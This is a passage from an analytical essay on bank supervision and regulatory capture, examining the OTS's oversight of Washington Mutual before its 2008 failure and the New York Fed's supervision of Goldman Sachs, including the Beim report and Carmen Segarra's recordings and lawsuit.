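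Pierre Chaigneau, a finance scholar, generalizes the point in the Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*. In good times, depositors assume that the average bank is sound, so a supervisor who singles out the weak ones may start runs on them. In a crisis, depositors suspect every bank, and detailed results can reassure them about the strong ones. But if a supervisor published only when the system was in danger, depositors would learn to treat publication as a warning. Silence in good times would also hide an examiner's leniency while there is still time to correct a bank cheaply.

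## Washington Mutual and the regulator it paid for

Washington Mutual Bank (WaMu) was a savings association, or thrift, with $307 billion in assets. Its closure on 25 September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the Treasury. Outsiders know how the OTS handled the bank because two inquiries obtained the confidential papers. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) is based on examination files and interviews with examiners. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) adds internal e-mails.

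In January 2005 WaMu's board approved a move from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. WaMu later estimated that it made more than ten times as much from selling a subprime loan (a loan to a borrower with poor credit) as from selling a government-backed loan. It also lent heavily through "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the shortfall to their debt. By the end of 2007, option mortgages made up 47 percent of the home loans on its books. The debt was growing on 84 percent of these option mortgages by value, and WaMu had taken the borrower's word about income on nearly three-quarters of them. Some of the profit that reassured WaMu's supervisors was unpaid interest, which accounting rules let it count as earnings and which came to $1.42 billion in 2007.

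### Five years of findings

In every examination from 2003 onward, the OTS criticized WaMu's underwriting, the checks a lender makes before granting a loan. The table combines the dates, ratings and criticisms that the inspectors general took from the agency's files.

| Report or letter | What the OTS criticized | Composite rating | Action on safety and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Underwriting less than satisfactory; poor monitoring of outside brokers | 2 | None |
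| September 2004 | Underwriting still less than satisfactory, partly because of a sales culture focused on market share | 2 | None |
| August 2005 | Still less than satisfactory; market conditions were hiding potentially higher risk | 2 | None |
| August 2006 | Some improvement, but subprime underwriting less than satisfactory | 2 | None |
| September 2007 | Subprime underwriting still less than satisfactory; weak oversight of brokers | 2 | None |
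| February 2008 | Losses and deteriorating loans | 3 | Board resolution in March |
| September 2008 | Failure to manage underwriting risks that WaMu's own reviewers had long reported | 3, then 4 | Memorandum of understanding on 7 September |

According to the Senate subcommittee, the OTS noted in 2004 that WaMu's own quality reviewers had found critical errors in as many as 57.3 percent of the loans in some samples. In 2007, examiners noted that WaMu had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 brokers.

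The subcommittee counted over 500 "serious deficiencies" between 2004 and 2008, which seems too high. The inspectors general counted 545 OTS findings of all kinds from 2003 to 2008, only 397 of them from 2004 or later. The OTS sorted its findings into criticisms, recommendations and observations, and classed 42 of those 397 as criticisms, the most serious kind. Criticisms fell from 25 in 2003 to one in 2007, then rose to 16 in 2008. Part of the decline may reflect improvement in ordinary lending, but the decline coincided with WaMu's move into riskier loans.

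In its records, WaMu marked 18 percent of the criticisms from 2003 to 2006 as repeats. The true share may be higher, because WaMu stopped marking repeats in 2006. The matters that examiners raised with the board recurred far more often. Weak underwriting of home loans and weak company-wide risk management appeared in every report from 2004 to 2008.

The OTS largely relied on WaMu's own database to track whether the bank had fixed its problems. Examiners said they checked the entries, but the inspectors general reviewed eight status reports and found examiners' sign-offs on only three, and only for some of the findings. In October 2007 the OTS added a tracking function to its own computer system. It later said WaMu was the only thrift it knew of that was missing from that system, and that WaMu had been left out "for a variety of reasons".

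### Why the rating stayed at 2

Examiners told the inspectors general that WaMu was making money and its borrowers were paying, so a lower rating for asset quality would have been hard to justify. Under the OTS handbook, however, recent profits and low losses were not enough to excuse a high exposure to credit risk. WaMu's credit officers had told the board in 2005 that losses on the new loans would probably lag by several years. The OTS had asked WaMu to put the strategy in writing and get the board's approval. It did not object to the result, although it noted that WaMu's five-year plan lacked a robust way of managing the added risk.

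When examiners made significant findings about a business line, WaMu often gained time by replacing the manager and then asking the OTS to let the new one carry out a new plan. Each request was reasonable on its own. But OTS policy generally called for formal enforcement when an institution had materially failed to keep its earlier promises, and the OTS never took formal action over WaMu's lending or risk controls.

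### The fees and the charter

Most of the OTS's funding came from assessments, the fees it charged the thrifts it supervised. WaMu paid 12 to 15 percent of those fees from 2003 to 2008. Assessments totaled $267.3 million in 2008, and 12 to 15 percent of that would be $32 million to $40 million.

A bank could choose its supervisor by choosing its charter. WaMu's parent company owned a second bank, in Seattle, which the FDIC and the State of Washington supervised. On 1 January 2005 the parent merged that bank into WaMu, which ended the state's examinations and left the OTS as the sole primary supervisor. The inspectors general describe this as a consolidation and do not suggest that WaMu did it to escape the other two supervisors. Still, WaMu lost two sets of examiners in the same month that its board approved the high-risk strategy.

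A thrift could also leave the OTS, and take its fees with it, by switching to a bank charter. The inspectors general do not report that WaMu threatened to do this, but the OTS supervised no other thrift of its size and would have known how much fee income it would lose if WaMu left. In May 2007 the OTS director, John Reich, wrote in an e-mail quoted by Financial Planning that WaMu's chief executive wanted to have lunch and was "my largest constituent, asset-wise". The word "constituent" suggests that Reich saw the bank as someone to represent, though it does not show that he changed a decision for its sake.

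The OTS spent 17,825 hours on its 2003 examination of WaMu and 31,521 on the one it began in January 2007, so the fees WaMu paid did not reduce inspections. If the fees had any effect, they made the OTS more patient with what its examiners found.

### Two weak agreements in 2008

WaMu lost $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and in February 2008 the OTS lowered its composite rating to 3. The OTS then asked for an informal board resolution, which WaMu's own regulatory relations officer drafted. The plan behind the resolution was a four-page slide presentation about selling the bank or raising capital, and it did not mention the lending problems the OTS had found earlier. Two OTS regional managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections and that WaMu had broken past promises, but the regional director approved it.

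In the summer the OTS prepared a memorandum of understanding, which was also informal. WaMu's chief executive pressed for delay, citing the work already under way. On 1 August the OTS sent a draft that required an outside consultant to review the performance of WaMu's board. Three days later WaMu asked the OTS to remove that requirement, and the OTS did so, although its examiners had criticized the board for years. WaMu and the OTS signed the memorandum on 7 September, 18 days before the bank closed. Scott Polakoff, the OTS's deputy director, called it a "benign supervisory document", apart from its terms on capital.

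### The insurer asks to look

The FDIC, which insured WaMu's deposits, estimated that liquidating the bank in 2008 would have cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the insurance fund. The one FDIC examiner assigned to WaMu full time graded the risk to the fund on a separate scale from A (low) to E (serious). The grade fell from B to B/C in mid-2004, to C in mid-2007, to D in early 2008 and to E that spring.

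To send more examiners, the FDIC needed the OTS's consent. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, it first had to show that a bank was in poor or worsening condition, which the inspectors general called circular because the FDIC needed access in order to judge the risk. It asked every year from 2005:

- In 2005 the OTS agreed, but kept the FDIC out of Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime affiliate, because it belonged to the parent company and not to the bank.
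- In 2006 the OTS refused. It argued that the FDIC had not disputed any of its findings and would receive the results of its work anyway. The FDIC replied that it did not need a disagreement to justify looking at so large a risk. About two months later the OTS let the FDIC's assigned examiner work at WaMu while its own team was there, but all his requests for information had to go through the OTS.
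- In 2007 the OTS agreed but barred the FDIC from the home-loan files, on the ground that reading them was examination work and not insurance work.
- In 2008 the OTS agreed again, while complaining that nine FDIC examiners were a lot.

The FDIC wanted the loan files because it doubted that OTS examiners had reviewed them well enough to understand the risk. Yet it accepted the composite rating of 2 until 2008. Much like the OTS's examiners, the FDIC's reasoned that the risks had not yet turned into losses and that nobody could have predicted such a collapse in house prices and the mortgage market.

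The agencies finally disagreed in May 2008, when the FDIC objected to the OTS's plan to keep WaMu's rating at 3. Using a new model that projected losses further ahead than the usual analysis, the FDIC calculated that WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS replied that the model's assumptions were faulty and that WaMu had enough capital after its parent company added $2 billion in July. On 11 August the FDIC argued in writing for a 4. When it took the matter to OTS headquarters on 8 September, the OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices had to finish their discussion first. Two days later the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, told WaMu directly about the disagreement, and Reich wrote to his deputy: "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman."

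Both agencies lowered the rating to 4 on 18 September, a week before WaMu closed. The FDIC could legally act alone, but only after making a formal recommendation, giving the OTS 60 days and winning a vote of its own board, on which the OTS director sat. Officials decided that persuasion would be easier.

### The run and the OTS's defence

Depositors had already withdrawn large sums from WaMu in July, after another thrift, IndyMac, failed. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, collapsed on 15 September, and over the next eight days WaMu lost a net $16.7 billion in deposits. On the day it closed, it still met the legal standard for a "well capitalized" bank, so the 1991 law on banks short of capital never applied. The FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion.

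These facts support the OTS's defence. Its examiners had described the bank's weaknesses, and the loans were performing while the examiners kept its rating at 2. A panic that neither WaMu nor the OTS controlled then forced the bank to close before its capital ran out. OTS officials also blamed short sellers, who bet on a falling share price. In his formal reply to the inspectors general, the acting director, John Bowman, emphasized that the bank failed during a downturn and that its failure cost the insurance fund nothing.

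The run explains why WaMu closed that Thursday better than it explains why the bank was so weak. By early 2008 WaMu's managers expected to lose between $12 billion and $19 billion on home loans, and the inspectors general thought it was only a matter of time before losses used up the required capital. The OTS had also misjudged the danger of a run. In September 2007, after the subprime market had collapsed, it raised WaMu's liquidity rating to 1, the best score. The insurance fund avoided a loss because a buyer came forward, which is little evidence of the quality of supervision.

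The inspectors general admit that it is speculative whether firmer action would have saved WaMu, and they blame the failure mainly on the bank's managers. But the OTS could have limited the damage. WaMu made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007, while examiners were repeating their findings about its lending practices.

### Which explanation fits

Blindness fits this case worst of the four explanations for a supervisor's inaction, because the OTS recorded the problems in its own reports. Examiners underestimated the size of the losses but knew what would cause them.

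Reasonable patience is a more plausible explanation for the OTS's conduct, at least until 2006. The FDIC had no comparable stake in WaMu's fees, since the law kept it from charging the bank any premium from 2003 to 2006, and it would have to pay if the bank failed. It still thought a rating of 2 was right. This is the best evidence against the claim that the OTS gave WaMu a good rating in return for its fees. It isn't conclusive, because the FDIC had to rely largely on the OTS's work and could not read the loan files. Patience was harder to justify by 2007, when the OTS had heard the same promises for several years and had its own policy for what to do when a bank broke them.

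In October 2007 the OTS issued a formal order against WaMu, its largest source of fees, over the bank's controls on money laundering. It had the power to confront WaMu and, in that area, the will, so lack of authority does not explain its conduct. The two regional managers whose objections the regional director set aside in March 2008 did lack support, as did the FDIC, whose powers depended at each step on the agency it wanted to overrule.

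The strongest evidence that the OTS yielded to WaMu comes from 2008. Over its own staff's objections, the OTS accepted a resolution that the bank had written. It also dropped the review of the board within weeks of WaMu's request, with no new fact on record to justify the change. HousingWire quotes the Senate subcommittee's conclusion that the OTS showed "an unusual amount of deference" to WaMu's management. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) interprets the Senate findings as regulatory capture.

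That is probably right about 2008, though the FDIC is a flawed comparison because it was not a neutral judge of how much patience WaMu deserved. William Isaac, the former FDIC chairman, pointed out that summer that a primary supervisor wants to rehabilitate a bank, whereas an insurer wants to resolve its problems early, while the bank is still worth something to a buyer. For the years before 2008, the records show deference, but they don't show whether fees, familiarity or faith in rising house prices caused that deference.

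### What a second supervisor added

The FDIC had its own money at risk, which made it worry more than the OTS did, and somewhat sooner. But the rules tied premiums to the composite rating and to capital, so the FDIC's own grades did not affect what it charged. It charged WaMu $215.7 million for 2007 and the first half of 2008, of which a credit from Congress covered all but $51.3 million. It had a chance to adjust the premium slightly in late 2007 and declined.

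The FDIC's most useful contribution may have been getting the OTS to make WaMu open its books to possible buyers in March 2008. JPMorgan Chase made an offer, which WaMu refused. Seeing the books early probably helped JPMorgan buy the bank quickly in September, and so helped protect the deposit insurance fund. Because the FDIC pressed for a specific step, it did not first have to win the argument about WaMu's rating.

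### What depositors and investors could not know

WaMu's published accounts disclosed its losses, the unpaid interest it booked as income and its concentration of loans in California, but not that examiners had found its underwriting unsatisfactory year after year. That finding mattered directly to investors who bought WaMu's loans, many of them packaged into securities, and to the private investors who put $7 billion into its parent in April 2008. The private investors could study the bank, but the OTS's findings and its new rating were confidential.

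Publishing only the rating would have made matters worse before 2008, because a depositor checking it in the autumn of 2007 would have read that WaMu was fundamentally sound and had excellent liquidity. Publishing the examiners' findings would have been far more informative. Readers could have seen the same faults recur each year and asked why WaMu's rating hadn't changed.

Secrecy did not prevent a run either. During 2008 newspapers reported that regulators were taking enforcement action against WaMu. The OTS was considering only an informal agreement but did not say so, so depositors had to judge the rumour without knowing this. Disclosure might have calmed some of them, or it might equally have started the withdrawals in February, when the rating fell. WaMu would then have had seven more months to find capital or a buyer.

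### The end of the OTS

A bill to eliminate the OTS was already moving through Congress when the inspectors general reported in April 2010. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* said the inquiries strengthened the case of the agency's critics. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, abolished the OTS. A year later, the OCC took over supervision of federal thrifts, the FDIC of state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve of their holding companies.

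Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had depended on a single bank for up to 15 percent of its fees. The arrangement behind that dependence remains, since the OCC is also funded by assessments on the banks it supervises, and a bank can still exchange a federal charter for a state one. The inspectors general had asked for a narrower change that would let the FDIC examine any large bank's risks without first proving to another supervisor that the bank was in trouble. The FDIC agreed and began to renegotiate the 2002 agreement.

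## The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs, 2009–2014

Unlike the OTS, which depended on its largest bank for fees, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no such reason to please Goldman Sachs, because the Federal Reserve earns its income mainly from the securities it holds. Yet in 2009 the New York Fed's own staff described it as too deferential to the banks it supervised. In 2011 and 2012, one of its examiners secretly recorded her colleagues discussing how hard to press Goldman.

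The New York Fed is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks that, with a Board of Governors in Washington, make up the Federal Reserve System. It supervises the holding companies of several of the country's largest banks. Goldman, an investment bank, became a bank holding company under its supervision during the 2008 crisis. Goldman did not fail afterwards, so nobody can judge its examiners by whether the bank failed, as people did with WaMu's. The evidence is about how the examiners reached their decisions.

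### What the New York Fed's staff told David Beim

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former investment banker, to find out why the institution had missed the approaching crisis. Beim could ask anyone any question as long as the results stayed secret, according to ProPublica, which published the fullest account of these events with the radio programme *This American Life* in September 2014. He and eight senior members of the New York Fed's staff interviewed dozens of employees. Beim later told the Senate Banking Committee that the report was largely in the words of this team and its witnesses (*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, 2015).

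The 27-page report blamed the New York Fed's culture. Examiners were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Managers wanted everyone to agree on a finding before it went to the bank, and each round of compromise could weaken its language and the accompanying demands. The examiners who managed relations with a bank acted as gatekeepers, and colleagues complained that they deferred too much to the bank's managers. The report said "a number of people" believed this deference had made supervisors less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One manager had told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to delete that remark, and he refused.

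The report also concluded that acting on a problem was harder than recognizing it. Staff had identified many potential problems before the crisis and done nothing about them. Beim recalled long presentations on the growing risks, none of which ended with a proposal for what to do. OTS examiners had similarly identified problems at WaMu and done little about them.

Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some were "disruptive personalities". He wanted the New York Fed to rate employees on their willingness to speak up and contradict their managers. He also thought senior managers should keep telling staff that it was their duty to do so.

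Secrecy probably made the report better, because Beim's team felt free to be blunt when writing only for internal readers. This is the traditional argument for keeping examinations confidential. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside could ask whether Dudley had followed the advice. Beim gave Dudley a draft, Dudley thanked him, and they did not discuss it again for five years. In 2011 the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed.

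### Two kinds of examiner in one bank

After Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over large banks in 2010, the New York Fed reorganized its examination teams. Previously, relationship managers stationed at each bank called in specialists for in-depth reviews. The New York Fed renamed the relationship managers "business-line specialists" and told them to study how the bank made its money. It also moved the risk specialists into the banks permanently, each to examine a single area such as credit risk or legal compliance. Risk specialists answered both to a supervisor in their own field and to the senior New York Fed official at the bank, who was also in charge of the business-line specialists.

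Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011 as its legal and compliance specialist at Goldman. Johnathon Kim supervised her in that role. The New York Fed's senior official at Goldman was Michael Silva, a lawyer who had worked at the Fed since 1992 and had helped Beim with his inquiry, but had never been an examiner. Silva told his team that during the panic of September 2008 he had been so frightened that he went to the bathroom and vomited. He said he was telling them so they could push back if the experience was distorting his judgment.

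Within a month, Segarra was in conflict with the business-line specialists. They questioned her meeting minutes, and one doubted that she had heard a Goldman executive correctly. Another examiner who was present confirmed some of these incidents to ProPublica. Segarra bought a small recorder to have evidence in case anyone disputed what had happened, and eventually taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

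In a recording from January 2012, Kim told Segarra to be patient and not to expect the New York Fed's top managers to restrain the business-line specialists. Three days later, she met the compliance specialists assigned to the other large banks, and several had similar complaints. One said it was a struggle to know who had the final say over recommendations. The fight over authority was therefore not limited to Goldman, and Segarra's personality can't have been its only cause.

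Her manner did cause friction. In February, Kim praised her analysis and hard work but told her colleagues thought she had "sharper elbows". He advised her to sound less certain and to say "definitely" only when the others agreed. ProPublica, which had the recordings, found some basis for the criticism, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her superiors. A former colleague said her questions could be embarrassingly direct but all needed asking. Kim's advice would be ordinary in most offices, but at the New York Fed it meant teaching a new examiner the habit of consensus that Beim had told the institution to break.

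### The Santander deal

At 3:54 p.m. on Friday 6 January 2012, a Goldman executive e-mailed the New York Fed's team about a deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. The deal closed that Sunday.

European banks were weak at the time, and the European Banking Authority was requiring them to hold more capital. Santander reduced the amount of capital it needed by transferring some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman. Goldman would hold the shares for a few years and then return them, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. One New York Fed employee compared Goldman's role to "getting paid to watch a briefcase". Silva thought Goldman could make hundreds of millions more by trading on the shares while it held them. The deal let Santander announce that it had met its capital target six months early.

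Silva called the deal "legal but shady". He believed it was meant to make Santander look healthier than it was. But the day before his team met Goldman to discuss it, he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in", because the lawyer did not want him to claim powers that the Federal Reserve lacked. Silva still hoped to worry Goldman, and he told his team he wanted its executives to leave the meeting unsure what the supervisors thought.

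Segarra had found a clause in the contract that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the terms and obtain its "no objection". Silva was certain he had never given one. At the meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's benefit and did not oblige it to seek approval, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, a New York Fed lawyer praised Goldman's thoroughness. One examiner worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information, and suggested telling the bank not to take their curiosity as criticism.

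Prescott's theory that a bank reveals less when disclosure has worse consequences for it makes that examiner's worry understandable. But Goldman had to answer whatever the New York Fed asked, and the examiner was worried about the effect of asking questions, before anyone had proposed a penalty.

In the following weeks, the team discussed sending Goldman a letter that would express concern but require nothing. Segarra pointed out that Goldman might not have done the money-laundering checks that the Federal Reserve's guidance called for in such deals, which could have justified stronger action. According to ProPublica, the others ignored her. The recordings do not show whether the team sent the letter. Silva thought the questioning itself would make Goldman's executives hesitate next time.

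Dudley gave senators a fuller and more favourable account in November 2014. He said the New York Fed's lawyers had judged the deal legal and its staff had asked the Bank of Spain, which had no objection. The supervisors had also considered whether the deal could hurt Goldman's reputation badly enough to endanger the firm, and had concluded that it could not. He said they had responded to the "no objection" clause by making Goldman tell Santander that the New York Fed had not approved the deal, and show that it had not claimed such approval for other deals. If Dudley was right, the broadcast excerpts alone made the examiners seem more passive than they were.

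The general counsel's intervention is good evidence that Silva lacked the authority to block the deal, or at least lacked support from the people who decided how much authority he had. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that legality was the wrong test, and got Dudley to agree that a legal transaction might still threaten a bank's soundness, in which case supervisors might have to stop it. His agreement gives her objection only limited support, because Goldman was earning a fee for holding shares and the deal did not obviously endanger it. The deal might instead have misled people who relied on Santander's capital figures. The New York Fed needed no power over Goldman's business to warn the European Banking Authority, which had set the requirement that Santander was trying to meet, but Dudley did not know whether anyone at the New York Fed had contacted it.

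### Did Goldman have a conflict-of-interest policy?

An investment bank that advises a company on a sale while holding a stake in the buyer has a conflict of interest. Segarra's main task was to establish whether Goldman had a comprehensive, firm-wide policy on such conflicts as of 1 November 2011. Kim told her to use SR 08-08, a 2008 letter from the Board of Governors. It says that large banking organizations should have effective programmes for managing compliance risk, and it calls for a firm-wide framework for "assessing, controlling, measuring, monitoring and reporting" that risk.

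She worked on the question for nearly seven months and took part in at least 15 meetings about it, most of which Silva or Kim attended. The evidence she collected was mixed, though much of it favoured her conclusion:

- According to the minutes of a meeting in December 2011, a Goldman executive said that there was probably more than one document and "no one policy per se".
- Goldman took months to hand over its divisions' policies. Two divisions dated their first policy to December 2011, after the date she was examining, and another's policies were incomplete.
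- In April 2012 she asked Gwen Libstag, the Goldman executive in charge of managing conflicts, whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest. Libstag answered no.

On 21 March, Segarra reported to the New York Fed's legal and compliance team that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that complied with the letter. The team agreed that the finding belonged in the annual letter to Goldman, according to her complaint as summarized by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015). ProPublica reports that the compliance specialists reached a similar agreement in April, and another examiner who was there confirmed it.

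Silva was apparently ready to accept the finding until a meeting in May that Segarra missed because she was ill. At the meeting, a business-line specialist pointed out that Goldman did have a conflicts policy, in the Code of Conduct on its website. Silva thought the section defined conflicts of interest, prohibited them and told employees what to do about them. He wrote to Segarra that he was surprised to find a written policy after her "repeated and adamant assertions" that none existed.

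Segarra thought the code fell far short of what the letter called for. ProPublica sent it to two former bank examiners with compliance experience, who declined to be named. Both said it would not qualify as a firm-wide policy under the Federal Reserve's guidance. Silva had a point that Goldman had written something down, but Segarra had a stronger one that it did not meet the standard she had been told to apply.

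On 15 May, Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, met Segarra in Silva's office at Goldman and spent about 40 minutes trying to change her mind. Silva told her that she had to give up the view that Goldman had no policy of any kind, because Federal Reserve officials did not find that view credible and their lawyers had decided that Goldman did have a policy. He asked why they could not write that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra offered to take anyone through her evidence and said that her superiors were free to change her conclusion once she had submitted it, but Silva kept pressing her to change it herself. Eight days later, he dismissed her. On her recording of the dismissal, he says that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

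Silva's alternative would still have been a serious criticism of Goldman, and it might have survived the lawyers' review better than Segarra's. He told her that he was going to "lose this entire case" because of her fixation on whether a policy existed. He said he had already lost the argument over Santander by insisting that the deal was fraudulent, which made people stop taking him seriously. That account is hard to reconcile with the January recordings, in which he accepts that the deal was legal, but it explains what he was afraid of. The pressure he described came from inside the Federal Reserve. ProPublica reports no recording in which Goldman asks the New York Fed to soften the finding.

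Her offer to let her superiors overrule her is revealing because it would have left a record of the disagreement. If a superior had changed her finding after she submitted it, the files would have contained both versions and, probably, a reason for the change. If she had rewritten it herself, they would have shown a team in full agreement. Silva may only have wanted to spare himself another defeat, but doing as he asked would have removed the kind of evidence that inspectors general and congressional committees rely on after a bank fails.

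Nobody outside knows what the annual letter finally told Goldman about its policy, because the letter is confidential supervisory information.

### A finding that the whistleblower law did not cover

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013, claiming that they had fired her for her finding and for refusing to change it. The New York Fed asked the court to seal parts of her complaint and its attachments, saying that they contained confidential supervisory information.

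Segarra's only federal claim relied on a 1989 law, later amended, that bars banking agencies from dismissing employees for providing information about a possible "violation of any law or regulation", gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or certain other kinds of wrongdoing. In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), Judge Ronnie Abrams assumed that Segarra's allegations were true, as courts must at that stage, but still dismissed the case.

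The judge held that SR 08-08 was neither a law nor a regulation. The letter uses "should" and never "must", and the Board of Governors had not put it out for public comment or published it in the Code of Federal Regulations. Segarra replied that the Federal Reserve enforced the letter as if it were binding, and cited orders against large banks. The judge read eight such orders, including one against Goldman from September 2011, and found that each required a compliance plan consistent with the letter but called the letter "guidance".

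The judge also ruled that the law did not protect Segarra's refusal to change her finding, because it covers employees who provide information, and refusing to alter information does not in itself provide any. At the hearing, Segarra's lawyer argued that her examination had also uncovered violations of actual laws. But the complaint attributed her dismissal only to the finding under SR 08-08, and the judge refused to let her amend the complaint a second time.

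Judge Abrams did not decide whether Goldman had complied with the letter, and she did not need to decide why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra. She wrote that the finding "may well have been important" but that Congress had not protected it. Her ruling matters beyond this lawsuit because much of an examiner's work is judging whether a bank manages its risks prudently, and the standards for that are often in guidance. On her reading, an examiner who reports that a bank has broken a minor regulation has more protection than one who reports that its controls fall far short of what the Federal Reserve expects.

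The judge in Segarra's case also had a possible conflict of interest. The day before the hearing, she told both sides she had just learned that her husband, a partner in a law firm, was advising Goldman. She offered to step aside or postpone the hearing, and both sides declined. At the hearing, she questioned the strength of Segarra's claims. A week later, Segarra asked for more details about the possible conflict, and the judge replied that the timing suggested Segarra was trying to get a different judge.

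Segarra appealed, and on 23 September 2015 the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal. Its main opinion dealt with whether she could sue the three officials personally. The law covers people who perform a service for the FDIC, and she argued that the officials did so indirectly because the FDIC might benefit from the examination of Goldman. The judges called this argument "frankly quite silly". In a short companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the court agreed that her complaint against the New York Fed itself failed to state a valid claim. Judge Abrams had left her free to bring her state-law claims in state court.

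### What the recordings prove

Without the recordings, Segarra's account of the meeting on 15 May would have been her word against that of two officials. The recordings show that Silva pressed her to change her conclusion before she submitted it, told her the general counsel had restrained him over Santander, and cited her independence of judgment as the reason for dismissing her. They also include examiners' remarks about not upsetting Goldman.

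The New York Fed told ProPublica that it had dismissed her entirely for performance reasons, not because she had raised concerns about any institution. It "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Its explanation and hers may describe the same conduct. If the New York Fed regarded her refusal to adopt her colleagues' conclusion as poor performance, it could truthfully say it had dismissed her for performance. Beim had recommended rating such independence as a strength. But the recordings can't show how much weight her superiors gave to her manner, her earlier quarrels, or a sincere belief that she was wrong about the Code of Conduct.

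Goldman replied that it had "long had a comprehensive approach" to conflicts, and quoted Silva's e-mail as proof that Segarra was wrong. It added that she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there three times. She remembered four interviews, and said that she had applied to most of the large Wall Street banks over her career. Goldman's remark suggests that she held a grudge, but it doesn't answer Libstag's statement that the bank had no definition of a conflict. Goldman changed its conflicts policy after ProPublica's story appeared. Until then, according to Senator Sherrod Brown, it had allowed its investment bankers to hold shares in companies involved in deals they advised on, even though it had been part of a $110 million settlement two years earlier over its work on the sale of El Paso, an energy company.

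Dudley complained that the public had heard about 10 minutes out of 46 hours, and that he had been unable to listen to the rest. Warren answered that ten minutes of telling examiners to back off mattered even if the remaining hours were routine. Both had a point, because ten minutes of tape can prove that something happened but can't show how often. Segarra had also chosen what to tape, and the journalists then chose which parts to broadcast.

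The Beim report makes up for part of this weakness. It drew on interviews with dozens of people and was finished about two years before Segarra arrived, yet it described the same fear of contradicting superiors, weakening of findings through consensus, and quarrels between specialists and relationship managers. Beim told the senators that the recordings illustrated his findings "in technicolor". But the two sources are less independent than they look, because ProPublica read the recordings with the report in mind and set passages from the two side by side, so it was likely to pick passages that matched. The people Beim interviewed were also looking back after a disaster, when it was easy to believe that somebody should have been tougher.

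Evidence from elsewhere in the New York Fed is mixed. In 2009 a Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination of a unit of JPMorgan Chase, but the New York Fed did not carry it out. In 2012 the same unit lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades. Dudley blamed a lack of staff and said the OCC had primary responsibility, an explanation at least as plausible as deference. Robert Hockett, a law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, told the senators he had seen no capture himself. The general counsel had hired him partly as a contrarian, and the New York Fed had published his proposal on mortgages even though banks detested it. But Hockett had not worked in supervision, and he had heard several stories from friends and colleagues at the New York Fed and in Washington that sounded "remarkably like" Segarra's.

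Overall, this is good evidence that New York Fed examiners deferred to their superiors, but weaker evidence that they deferred to Goldman. It contains no sign that anyone traded leniency for money or a job. That distinction may matter less to the public than to the people involved, because if every review can weaken a finding and few strengthen one, the bank gains even when nobody intends to help it. Beim told the senators that this might also happen because examiners need insight into a bank's business that they can't get from figures, so they depend on the goodwill of the people who can explain it. When he was a banker, supervisors had come to him to learn what a swap was, and they left with only an elementary understanding.

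### The Senate hearing and the reviews

A subcommittee of the Senate Banking Committee questioned Dudley on 21 November 2014, with Segarra in the room. He said the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. It now counted speaking up in examiners' annual reviews, and it required the teams at each bank to spend more time at headquarters. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve made the important decisions about the largest banks, and the New York Fed supplied only 3 of its 16 members. Examiners also compared several banks at once on the same subject, to check the findings of teams that had grown used to one bank's habits.

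Beim doubted that the committee would help much. He thought people at the Federal Reserve already marched "like an army" and needed more independent judgment, not more people to approve each decision. A committee makes it harder for one bank to win over the officials who decide, but it also adds a layer where someone can weaken a finding. Beim put most of his hope in stricter limits on leaving a supervisory agency to work for any bank. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that long bans would leave the agencies with staff who never wanted to leave and had little reason to care. He preferred simpler rules and no supervisory role for the Federal Reserve.

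Senator Jack Reed traced the problem to how the New York Fed chooses its president. Dudley, the president at the time, had worked at Goldman for 21 years. He replied that the bankers on the New York Fed's board had played no part in the choice since the Dodd-Frank Act. The other directors choose the president, with the approval of the Board of Governors. Reed pointed out that banks elect some of those directors. He wanted the US president to nominate the head of the New York Fed and the Senate to confirm the choice, as they do for other leading bank supervisors. This would remove one reason to suspect capture, but it might not prevent it, since the OTS director during WaMu's decline was also a presidential appointee.

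Dudley and Warren also disagreed about what examiners are for. Warren described them as police officers on patrol, while Dudley preferred to compare them to fire wardens, who make sure a building is run well enough not to burn down. He thought the rise in bank capital since 2009 was the fairest measure of the New York Fed's work. But much of that capital came from new rules and annual stress tests, so it is weak evidence of how resident examiners behave when they disagree with a bank.

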